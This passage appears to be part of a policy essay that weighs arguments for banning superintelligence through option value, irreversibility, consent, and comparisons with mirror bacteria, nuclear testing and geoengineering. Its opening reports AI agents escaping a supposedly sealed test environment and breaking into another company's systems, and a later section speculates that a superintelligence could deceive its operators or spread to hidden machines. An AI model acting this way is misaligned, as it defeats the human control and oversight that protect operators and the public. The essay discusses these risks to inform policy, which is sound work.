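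Isolation has proved less dependable too. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents in a supposedly sealed environment. Some of them found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI realised this only afterwards. The incident is evidence that a leading developer could not contain the systems it had, which makes one part of the feared mechanism more credible, though it is not evidence that a stronger system would try to kill anyone.

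Some findings would still count in favour of relaxing a ban. One would be that researchers had correctly predicted, over several generations of models, how the next, more capable model would behave under pressure. Another would be a reliable way to identify a model's aims from its internal workings. Researchers could test such a method by having one team train a hidden goal into a model and a second team, not told the goal, try to find it. Repeated success as models grew more capable would answer the claim that nobody can know what these systems are aiming at. Repeated failure, or a method that worked on small models but failed on larger ones, would strengthen the case for a ban, as the Antarctic measurements strengthened the case against CFCs.

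The biologists also had an advantage because they sorted experiments by danger and allowed the safer ones first. They could then lift the restriction in parts as evidence came in. The Statement on Superintelligence treats the whole class of AI systems as one, so it does not provide for lifting a ban in stages.

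## Harm that cannot be undone

The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 gave up little. If they had continued and their fears had been right, nobody could have retrieved the bacteria that escaped. Work that was paused by mistake can usually resume later, but the harm from going ahead by mistake may be permanent. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence rely heavily on this difference, though they use "irreversible" to mean several things.

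### What people mean by "irreversible"

Damage is irreversible when nobody can repair it. Extinction is the extreme case, and most arguments for prohibiting superintelligence rely on it. Lesser damage varies in how reversible it is. A felled forest can grow back, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering now that countries have stopped making CFCs. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that the practical question is often how much it would cost to restore what was lost.

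A technology is irreversible when nobody can recall it after its release. Anyone who has an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can copy them. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online, and Meta had no way to get them back. Proposals to stop companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models rely on this irreversibility. An irreversible release is not always a disaster, however, since LLaMA was too weak to cause a catastrophe.

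A social arrangement is irreversible when the people in it cannot leave. Sunstein gives the example of marriage where divorce is difficult, which gives couples a reason to be more careful beforehand. The AI equivalent is permanent loss of human control. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt cites a December 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute described a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". People might survive this and even live comfortably, but they could no longer change course. A human dictatorship that used AI to detect every plot against it might last as long, without any AI system escaping human control.

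One kind of irreversible harm can lead to another, since a stolen model might cause irreparable damage. But different kinds call for different rules, because a ban on publishing weights would not prevent a company from losing control of a system it hasn't released.

Irreversibility is a weaker ground for the other proposed bans. When an autonomous weapon kills someone by mistake, the harm is permanent, but the same is true when a soldier does. Campaigners can still argue that cheap designs for autonomous weapons would spread and could not be recalled. Social scoring can do great harm while it lasts, but a legislature can normally abolish it.

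### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives the classic account of why irreversibility should affect a decision. It considers officials who must decide whether to open a virgin redwood forest to loggers before they know how much people will value the forest in future. If they keep the forest, they can still sell the timber later if few people turn out to care about it, but they cannot restore a logged forest if people turn out to treasure it. Keeping the forest therefore has an extra value, called option value, because the officials can choose later when they know more. They should count the loss of that option against logging.

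The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, credits all three economists and uses the narrower term "quasi-option value" for what a decision-maker gains by waiting for information before committing irreversibly. This value exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain, at least one choice is irreversible, and there is some prospect of learning more.

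Unlike the worst-case rule, this reasoning works for someone who cares only about expected value, though it needs at least rough probabilities.

Sunstein turned the idea into a rule for regulators, the "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle". *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes it as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. The American judge Richard Posner had made a similar argument about climate change. He argued that because greenhouse gases build up and stay in the atmosphere, modest cuts in emissions now preserve the option of stopping or slowing warming later at a lower cost.

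### A worked example

Suppose a government can let developers build a superintelligence now or make them wait a few years. The system has a 90% chance of turning out well, scored at +100, and a 10% chance of going badly, scored at −500. With these invented scores, building now looks worthwhile. Waiting multiplies every score by 0.95, because later outcomes count slightly less.

| Choice | System would go well (0.9) | System would go badly (0.1) | Expected value |
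|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +100 | −500 | +40 |
| Wait, learn the truth, build only if safe | +95 | 0 | +85.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | +95 | −475 | +38 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Irreversibility favours delay only if people learn enough in the meantime. If the government learns the truth while it waits, it avoids the disaster and keeps nearly all of the benefit, so waiting is worth more than twice as much as building now. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble later and has lost 2 points.

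*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two ways economists measure the gain. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who will wait anyway, which is 85.5 − 38, or 47.5. The option value used in investment theory is the value of waiting minus the value of building now, which is 85.5 − 40, or 45.5.

The example also depends on the harm being irreversible. If developers could switch off a bad system after losing only 50 points, building now would be worth 85 points. Waiting for complete information would add only half a point, so trying the system out would be almost as good a way to learn as waiting.

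Real tests would probably be imperfect. If tests during the wait caught half of the dangerous systems and never rejected a safe one, waiting would be worth 61.75. For waiting to beat building now, they would need to catch only about 4% of dangerous systems, so a short delay is easy to defend on these figures. A long delay is harder to defend, because if the research took ten such periods, the tests would need to catch about 54%. After sixteen periods, waiting would be worth less than building now even if the tests were perfect.

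### Permanent bans and conditional bans

Never building is the worst choice in the table because it gives up the option that the argument was meant to protect. If the chance of disaster rose to one half, building now would be worth −200, and a permanent ban would be much better. But the ban would still be worse than waiting and learning the truth, which would be worth +47.5. On this reasoning, a permanent ban is never better than a conditional one, and is equally good only if no possible discovery would justify building.

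A conditional ban keeps open the option of building the technology later, as long as someone could meet its conditions. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a conditional ban, so option value is a stronger argument for it than for an outright ban. A later legislature can repeal an outright ban, but legislators who intend a ban to be permanent have no reason to fund research into whether to lift it.

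A practical argument for making a ban permanent anyway is that companies with a fortune at stake would press officials to declare too early that the conditions for lifting it had been met, and that mistake could be irreversible. This is a serious worry, but it is about whether officials can be trusted, which is a separate argument from option value.

### Is every act irreversible?

Sunstein himself raises the objection that every act is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. If a government delays drilling for oil by five years, nobody gets the oil when they would have had it. A ban on AI also causes permanent losses, including the deaths of people whom an earlier cure would have saved.

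One reply is that irreversibility matters only when the change is bad and large. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent, but preventing it doesn't require a special principle. This reply is correct, but it makes irreversibility part of how serious a harm is, so irreversibility would add little to the argument about catastrophe.

Option value gives a better reply, because it concerns which choices remain. People who delay a system lose some benefits for good, but they can still build it later and enjoy the rest, whereas extinction leaves nobody to choose. The worked example already accounts for the benefits lost through waiting by taking 5% off every score. Those losses may outweigh the gains from delay, but they don't invalidate the argument.

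The objection becomes stronger if a ban would itself close off choices. Governments might need intrusive inspections to enforce it and might never give them up. Some other catastrophe that AI could have prevented might also happen during the ban. Sunstein accepts that there may be "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and that people then have to compare the losses on each side. He did so for climate change and concluded that the permanent harm from warming justified the unrecoverable cost of cutting emissions. Anyone who wants a ban on superintelligence has to make the same comparison, because showing that the losses on one side are irreversible is not enough to justify a ban.

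Sunstein also describes a second meaning of irreversible loss, from environmental ethics. When a species dies out, people lose something unique that they did not value in the way they value money. Human extinction would surely be such a loss, which is a reason to be wary of scoring it as −500. But he says this meaning does not point to any particular policy, and the people who would die while waiting for a cure are unique too.

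### Can anyone learn whether a system is safe without building it?

If the answer is no, the option argument for delay fails. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to answering no, because they think work on weak systems reveals little about strong ones. In the example, they would expect waiting to be worth 38 rather than 85.5. Their case for a ban rests on how likely they think disaster is, not on option value.

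Some developers argue from the same premise that the most capable systems should be built, because safety researchers need to study problems that do not appear in smaller ones. That is a good reason to build a system whose failures people can repair, but not one whose first failure might be irreversible.

Other researchers think people can learn a good deal beforehand from weaker models, for instance by testing predictions about the next generation. Each step means building something new, but the steps are small. People can correct a mistake as long as the newest system is still weak enough to control, but nobody knows which step would be the last safe one.

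This kind of research will probably catch some dangerous systems and miss others. In the example, catching some is enough to justify a short delay, if somebody does the research. The Statement calls for a scientific consensus but does not say who should carry out or pay for the research that could produce one.

### Mirror life

Biologists have faced the same question about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse all of these molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

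In December 2024, 38 scientists asked in the journal Science that nobody create mirror bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), reports that most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk, and that some had hoped to create them. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Katarzyna Adamala had worked towards mirror cells.

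Their argument starts from the fact that a mirror bacterium would function just like its natural counterpart if it had suitable food. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so its mirror version could too. These nutrients are common in nature and inside animals.

Other organisms, however, would have trouble fighting mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to identify an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria often slip through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the body normally clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many other predators might be unable to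 eat them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, so that they would die outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues do not think this is enough, because the bacteria might evolve a way around the safeguard, and once someone had built a safe version, others could fairly easily make one without the safeguard. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem.

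The scientists weighed this against small benefits, since mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. They therefore recommended a conditional ban, under which nobody would create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, while leaving most research on mirror molecules unrestricted.

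### The response in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 a conference at Asilomar issued an entreaty repeating the request. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Research funders responded more modestly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the UK's main public funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

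International bodies took up the warning in 2026. WHO agreed in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that mirror life offers few foreseeable benefits and could cause irreversible ecological disruption. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for governments to agree on "red lines" well before anyone can build a mirror organism. In July the research organisation RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which urges American policymakers to start on laws and treaties now because these take so long. They may have time, since *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that mirror life could be created in ten to 30 years.

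None of these documents is binding, so mirror life is a precedent for scientists asking for a ban, but not yet evidence that a ban works.

Scientists also disagree about the danger. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus (*"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"*, 2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He added that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. His points are reassuring about hospital patients, but less so about wild plants and animals, which are too numerous to treat with antibiotics.

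Researchers can investigate much of this dispute without creating the organism. They can expose immune cells to mirror molecules and work out which antibiotics do not depend on handedness. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, offers grants for such work. But SBS's *'Existential threat'* reports that some experts think many of the risks would become clear only if somebody created mirror life. Still, the biologists can learn while they wait, as the option argument requires.

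Scientists disagree more about where to draw the line. Some think a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would go too far, while others see it as a useful tool that is still a long way from a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 scientists, told BBC Science Focus that the line should not lie just before the final bad outcome, because crossing it even slightly would then put the world at risk. The same reasoning supports capping AI well below the level that people fear, though this would also forbid some systems that would have been harmless.

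### How far the comparison with AI goes

Mirror bacteria and advanced AI could both multiply. Bacteria divide, and a computer can copy a model's weights far faster than a cell divides. People could also remove the safeguards from either. Users who download an open model can cheaply retrain it to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Neither mirror bacteria nor AI would face opponents that had evolved to deal with it. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that people cannot watch mirror life develop and manage the harms as they appear, because the knowledge needed to make more of the organisms could spread quickly once one existed. The same argument applies to a dangerous AI model whose weights have leaked.

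A mirror bacterium could find food in soil, water and living bodies, whereas an AI model needs computers and electricity, and the most capable models need large numbers of specialised chips. People own those machines and can turn them off, which is a check that mirror bacteria would not face. But a superintelligence, unlike a bacterium, could plan, and it might be able to defeat that check by deceiving its operators or spreading to machines they do not know about. Comparing AI to mirror bacteria therefore understates the danger from a highly capable system and overstates it for a weaker one that merely copies itself.

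Biologists can also predict a good deal about how a mirror bacterium would grow, because it would be a reversed copy of an organism they have studied for over a century. Nobody has an equivalent model for superintelligence. Mirror organisms are also easier to define as a class, since an organism made entirely of mirror molecules either reproduces or does not, whereas AI systems become more capable by degrees.

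The largest difference is in what people would give up under a ban. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria, which appear to have no substantial benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave states a strategic advantage. Oehm considers the debate over mirror life easier than most because the useful mirror molecules are separate from the dangerous mirror bacteria. Aguirre hopes to separate Tool AI from superintelligence in the same way, but the abilities that make a system useful for research may also make it hard to control.

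If creating mirror life would bring a gain of +1 and a disaster would score −500, as in the AI example, never creating it is better than creating it now when the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. With the AI example's gain of +100, the chance would have to be above about 17%. A ban on mirror life is therefore easy to justify even if nobody learns anything while it lasts. The case for banning superintelligence depends much more on what people find out during the ban.

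## Risk imposed without consent

The arguments from catastrophe and irreversibility depend on how much people might lose, but another argument for a ban depends on whether they consented to the risk. A few companies are trying to build superintelligence, and if they cannot control it, they may kill billions of people who never agreed to the attempt. On this view, the developers wrong those people by exposing them to a grave risk, even if no harm results.

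Many who want a ban argue that AI developers are imposing risk on people without their consent. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its ban in force until there is "strong public buy-in". In Hardin's press release, Anthony Aguirre says that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence that month and said that "people throughout the world must determine that future", according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

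Coxon objects that the companies are risking people's lives without their consent, while Sanders objects that people have no say in the decision. These complaints are different, because someone who votes against a risky project and loses has had a say but has not consented.

### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Most people think the man wronged her, though philosophers disagree about why. John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk takes away some of a person's safe options, which limits her freedom even if no harm follows. Others reply that she lost nothing and that we should condemn only the man's recklessness. Either view is enough to justify a law against what he did, and drunk driving is likewise illegal even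 when the driver hits no one.

The strongest objection is that a right against all unconsented risk would forbid ordinary activities. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and an aircraft can fall on someone who has never flown. Nobody could get consent from all these people. Anyone who wants to ban superintelligence for lack of consent therefore needs a principle that forbids its risks but permits those of driving and flying.

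### Compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick starts from strong individual rights but allows some risky acts if the people who take the risks compensate anyone they harm. Drivers roughly follow this rule when they buy liability insurance. Nozick did not think compensation makes every violation acceptable, because people would live in fear if anyone willing to pay could injure them, and someone compensated afterwards has lost the chance to refuse or ask for a higher price.

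Nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation after extinction, so a developer could only compensate people for the risk in advance, as employers do when they pay extra for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one expected death at about $13 million when it judges safety measures. At that rate, compensation for a 0.38% chance of death, the median superforecaster's estimate for extinction from AI by 2100, would be about $49,000 per person. Paying all Americans would cost around $17 trillion, more than half of what the US economy produces in a year. Most of the people at risk live in other countries and would also have to be paid, and some people would refuse any amount.

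### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon developed the view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Each person objects on her own behalf, so a million people's small gains do not simply add up to outweigh one person's death.

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk before or after the outcome is known. Johann Frick compares the two approaches in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed. Judged afterwards, choosing the second vaccine looks wrong, because about a thousand children will have died and a paralysed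 leg would have been far better for each of them. Frick thinks the doctors may still choose it, because it was a good bet for every child beforehand and they can therefore justify it to each one.

Driving is also easier to defend when judged beforehand. Some people will certainly die on the roads, but nearly everyone can expect to gain more from a society with cars than they risk. The two approaches differ less over extinction, because everyone would live or die together and no minority would die for the benefit of the rest. Nobody knows whether anyone will die at all, so even someone who judges by outcomes has to consider the odds. A contractualist therefore has to ask whether the gamble on superintelligence is good for each person, and it may be good for some people and not for others.

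The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but he allows exceptions when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, you and I put each other at risk when we drive, but we both benefit because we can get to work.

### Is the AI gamble different from driving?

Whether the risk from AI is much bigger than the risk from traffic depends on the estimate. An American has roughly a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a road crash, which falls between the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction and the AI researchers' 5%. Extinction would kill far more people than traffic does, but counting those deaths repeats the argument from catastrophe. A person who objects that she did not consent does so on her own behalf. She would die in either case, but extinction would also take her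 children and everything she hoped would outlast her.

Advocates can also point to who benefits. Most people both drive and walk, so they share the benefits of driving as well as its risks. With superintelligence, a few companies would build it and everyone else would bear the risk. The companies reply that everyone would share in the cures and the wealth. They may be right, but nothing yet obliges them to share, and a farmer in Malawi has little reason to rely on a promise from a firm in San Francisco. Hansson's test requires a working system for sharing the benefits, so building superintelligence seems to fail it at present, though a treaty that guaranteed everyone a share could change that.

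A nervous pedestrian can stay away from busy roads, but nobody can avoid a risk of human extinction. This difference matters, but being unable to opt out of a risk does not by itself make it wrong to impose. People under a flight path cannot fully avoid the risk from falling aircraft either, and few of them think airlines wrong them. We accept that risk because it is tiny and air travel is widely useful.

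None of these replies is enough alone, but together they distinguish AI from traffic, at least for anyone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is above a fraction of a percent. People exposed to traffic can also vote for lower speed limits or stricter driving tests, while most people exposed to AI have no comparable influence over the companies building it. That is a reason for a conditional ban that lasts until they have such influence, but a poor reason for a permanent one, because people can later consent.

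The argument also gives little reason to ban autonomous weapons. Soldiers do not consent to being shot at by human enemies either, so lack of consent cannot explain why machines in particular should not choose targets.

### Fallout from nuclear tests

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout landed on nearby inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. The Marshall Islanders, whose territory the United States governed on behalf of the United Nations, petitioned the UN to stop the tests.

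Smaller amounts of fallout travelled around the world. Strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium, passed from grass to milk to children's bones, and researchers in St Louis found it in baby teeth that families sent them. A UN scientific committee later estimated that the average dose worldwide peaked in 1963 at about 5% of natural background radiation. On the usual assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, that year's exposure gave each person a chance of fatal cancer of very roughly 1 in 200,000, well below a year's risk of dying in road traffic today.

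The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, forbade its parties to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. They could still test underground, provided that no radioactive debris crossed their borders. This rule closely fits the consent argument, because a government could still take risks at home but could no longer send fallout to people abroad who had no say.

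The signatories had other motives too. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both sides. They could detect atmospheric tests from a distance but could not agree on the inspections needed to police underground ones. They also gave up little, since they kept developing weapons underground for decades. The treaty's preamble does mention ending radioactive contamination, but not consent.

Australia made the consent argument explicitly in 1973, when it took France to the International Court of Justice. France had not joined the treaty and was still testing in the Pacific. Australia complained, among other things, that fallout was landing on its territory without its consent. France then said it would stop its atmospheric tests, and the court closed the case in 1974 without deciding whether Australia was right.

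If lack of consent justified the 1963 treaty, even a very small risk can be too much when the people exposed to it get little in return. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. But fallout certainly reached people after each large nuclear test, while a superintelligence might harm nobody. A more important difference is that the nuclear powers could move their tests underground, while the Hugging Face break-in suggests that AI developers have no equivalent place to test superintelligence. Without one, developers would give up much more under a ban than the nuclear powers did under the treaty, and people elsewhere would have no protection if work continued.

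### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, most likely with particles sprayed into the stratosphere. Nobody has the authority to choose the planet's temperature for everyone, but one country could deploy the technology and change the weather everywhere, perhaps reducing rainfall that farmers elsewhere depend on. In 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and other scholars proposed an international non-use agreement, under which governments would refuse to deploy the technology, fund its development or allow outdoor experiments. They argued that the risks are poorly understood, that the hope of a technical fix weakens efforts to cut emissions, and that no existing institution could control the technology fairly.

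SCoPEx, a small experiment planned at Harvard, had already raised this problem. Its scientists wanted to release a few kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. They intended to test the balloon first, without dust, over northern Sweden in June 2021. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of the region, objected in a joint letter with Swedish environmental groups. They complained that nobody had consulted them and said that a technology with consequences for the whole world should not advance without a global consensus. The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

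The balloon posed almost no danger to the Saami. They objected to the technology that the flight would help develop, and campaigners object to training runs for more capable AI models for the same reason. It is reasonable to demand a say before a project becomes too advanced to stop. But nobody can achieve full global consensus, so a ban that required it as a condition for lifting would be permanent.

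Such a ban would also bind people who want the technology. Chad Baum and colleagues surveyed more than 30,000 people in 30 countries and reported in a 2024 paper that support for climate intervention was higher in poorer countries than in rich ones. Many people in the poorer countries are already suffering from warming that they did little to cause and never agreed to. A ban made on their behalf would also need their consent.

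### Whose consent would count?

If every person had to agree, one refusal would stop any project. Even with 99.9% support worldwide, about eight million people would not have agreed. "Strong public buy-in" is a more practical standard, but it means broad support. That differs from the consent a patient gives before an operation, which other patients cannot give for her by voting.

National majorities have a similar problem. Voters can accept risks for their own country, as they do when they approve a nuclear power station, but Americans cannot accept a risk of extinction for Indians. Aguirre complained that nobody had asked humanity, then added "We did – and they think it's unacceptable", but the poll he meant covered only American adults. Opinion elsewhere may differ. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, about 80% of people in China and Indonesia thought AI products did more good than harm, compared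 with about 40% of Americans. The question was about products, so the result does not show that Indonesians would accept superintelligence, but it is a reason not to assume that American opinion represents theirs.

States could decide by treaty, as they did on nuclear tests. But some governments do not represent their people, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India. A treaty that most states joined would still be the closest thing to worldwide permission. The public may accept something like it. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll on who should determine the course of advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, with national government agencies close behind.

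It takes less evidence to show that people have not consented to a risk than to show that they have. If developers need permission from everyone they endanger, clear opposition in one large country shows that they don't have it, without polling the rest of the world.

### What the polls asked

American polls show opposition, but pollsters have asked quite different questions. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the most recent poll, by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Common Dreams reports a poll on the Sanders bill by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Two other polls come from organisations that want stricter rules for AI: AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation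 (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% for, 25% against |
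| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or have no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% only once proven safe and controllable, or never |

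Only Data for Progress asked about a permanent ban on superintelligence, and it combined this with a temporary pause, so its result does not show how popular either would be alone. The Bryson Gillette poll asked about companies building superintelligence, and someone who opposes that might accept a government project. In the AI Policy Institute's results, support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. That ban covered every system more powerful than today's, so the 21% figure does not show that voters would reject a ban on superintelligence alone.

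Polls about the pace of AI in general found caution but less support for stopping development. Public First surveyed six Western countries for Politico in mid-September 2026. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while 30% to 40% in each country wanted development to continue. Of the 2,064 Americans in that survey, 48% supported a pause, 31% wanted development to continue, and 22% were unsure, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

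Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. Only 30% wanted to pause the development of powerful systems while their safety was assessed, and another 47% wanted to slow it, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Just 5% wanted to speed it up.

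These results are good evidence that the public has not agreed to a race to superintelligence. They are weaker evidence that it wants a ban, since many people who reject the race would apparently accept strict rules instead.

### People who want the technology

A ban would also affect people who never agreed to it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and that very few want to stop it completely. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a 5% chance of extinction for a good chance of a cure.

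One answer is that she has a right not to be endangered but no right to an invention that does not exist yet. This is partly convincing. A company that chooses not to build superintelligence does not wrong her, but a government that bans it stops people who are willing to help her. If she could take the risk alone, as volunteers do when they try an experimental drug, the consent argument would give no reason to stop her. But she cannot take it alone, because it would also put everyone else's life at risk.

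Nozick thought that people who forbid a merely risky act should compensate those whom the rule disadvantages. On this view, a state that forbids a man with epilepsy to drive should help pay for his taxis. Governments that banned superintelligence could similarly spend much more on medical research, including research that uses less dangerous AI, though this might well come too late for someone with a year to live.

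Contractualists would compare her objection to a ban with other people's objections to the gamble. Suppose a successful superintelligence would give everyone five extra years of life and a failed one would kill everyone at once. The table shows how many years two people could expect to gain or lose if developers build superintelligence.

| Chance of catastrophe | 25-year-old with 60 years left | Patient with 1 year left |
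|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.75 | +4.7 |
| 10% | −1.5 | +4.4 |
| 20% | −8 | +3.8 |

At a 5% risk, both should want it built. At 10%, the young man would expect to lose years if it were built, but the patient would expect to lose more if it were banned, so a contractualist who compared only expected years would side with her. The answer changes at about 14%, and at 20% his objection to building is stronger than her objection to a ban. These numbers are invented, and a short ban would harm him much less than her, because he would probably live to see it end.

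At 10%, anyone with more than 45 years left to live is worse off under the gamble. That includes almost all children, who cannot vote and rarely appear in opinion polls.

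## Harm to people and minds that do not yet exist

Children cannot vote on superintelligence, but they are alive and can object to it later. Most of the people a catastrophe would affect have not been born, and if it ended humanity, they never would be. Supporters of a ban often say they are acting for these people, but it is not obvious how anyone can harm a person who does not exist.

### Jonas's rule against staking humanity

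In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had outgrown older ethics, which dealt mainly with how people treat their neighbours and contemporaries. Technology lets people affect everyone who comes after them, so Jonas rewrote Kant's categorical imperative to require that people act in ways whose effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life" (The Transnational, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, 2023). The word "genuine" means that bare survival is not enough. People whom machines kept comfortable but who decided nothing for themselves would probably not meet this standard.

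Jonas also discussed how far people may gamble with what belongs to others. Everyone does so a little, since nobody can foresee all the effects of an action. But he held that nobody may risk the existence or essential character of humanity. In his view, a leader may risk a nation's existence to save it from destruction, but not to improve a future that is already tolerable. He thought that most technical projects aim at improvement rather than rescue.

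Unlike Gardiner's worst-case rule, Jonas's rule applies even when people know the odds. If superintelligence had a known 1% chance of ending humanity, the rule would forbid building it for wealth or longer lives. Someone who thought building it was the only way to stop an engineered plague from killing everyone could claim Jonas's exception for rescue, but would have to show that nothing safer would work. Both rules need a threshold for how realistic a threat must be before it counts.

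### Worse lives, and lives that never happen

Superintelligence might leave future people with worse lives, or it might kill everyone alive now, so that future people never exist. Campaigners tend to combine these two concerns, but the arguments for them are different.

The claim about worse lives faces the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. In one of his examples, a very young girl has a child and gives him a poor start in life. We may think she should have waited, for the child's sake. But if she had waited, she would have had a different child, and this boy would never have been born. Her decision was worse for him only if his life is "worse than nothing".

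A technology policy can have the same effect on a whole population. Suppose a government must choose between a fast and a slow rollout of AI. The fast rollout makes people richer for a few decades but leaves later generations with automated institutions that nobody can reform, so life a century from now is worse. The choice also affects who is born, because it changes which workplaces close, where people move and whom they meet. Even couples who would have met anyway conceive at different times, and a child conceived a month later grows from a different egg and sperm.

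Suppose that each year the choice of policy changes who is born in one in ten of the births that the two policies would otherwise still have in common. After ten years, about 35% of babies would have been born under either policy. After fifty years the figure would be about 0.5%, and a century from now hardly anyone alive would have existed if the government had chosen differently.

| Outcome | People alive in 100 years | Wellbeing of each | Total wellbeing |
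|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rollout | 10 million (group A) | 80 | 800 million |
| Fast rollout | 10 million (group B) | 60 | 600 million |
| Extinction | None | None | 0 |

The scores are invented, and a life scored at 60 is well worth living. No one in group B can say that the fast rollout harmed them by leaving them worse off, because none of them would have existed under the slow rollout. Yet most people would say that the government chose badly.

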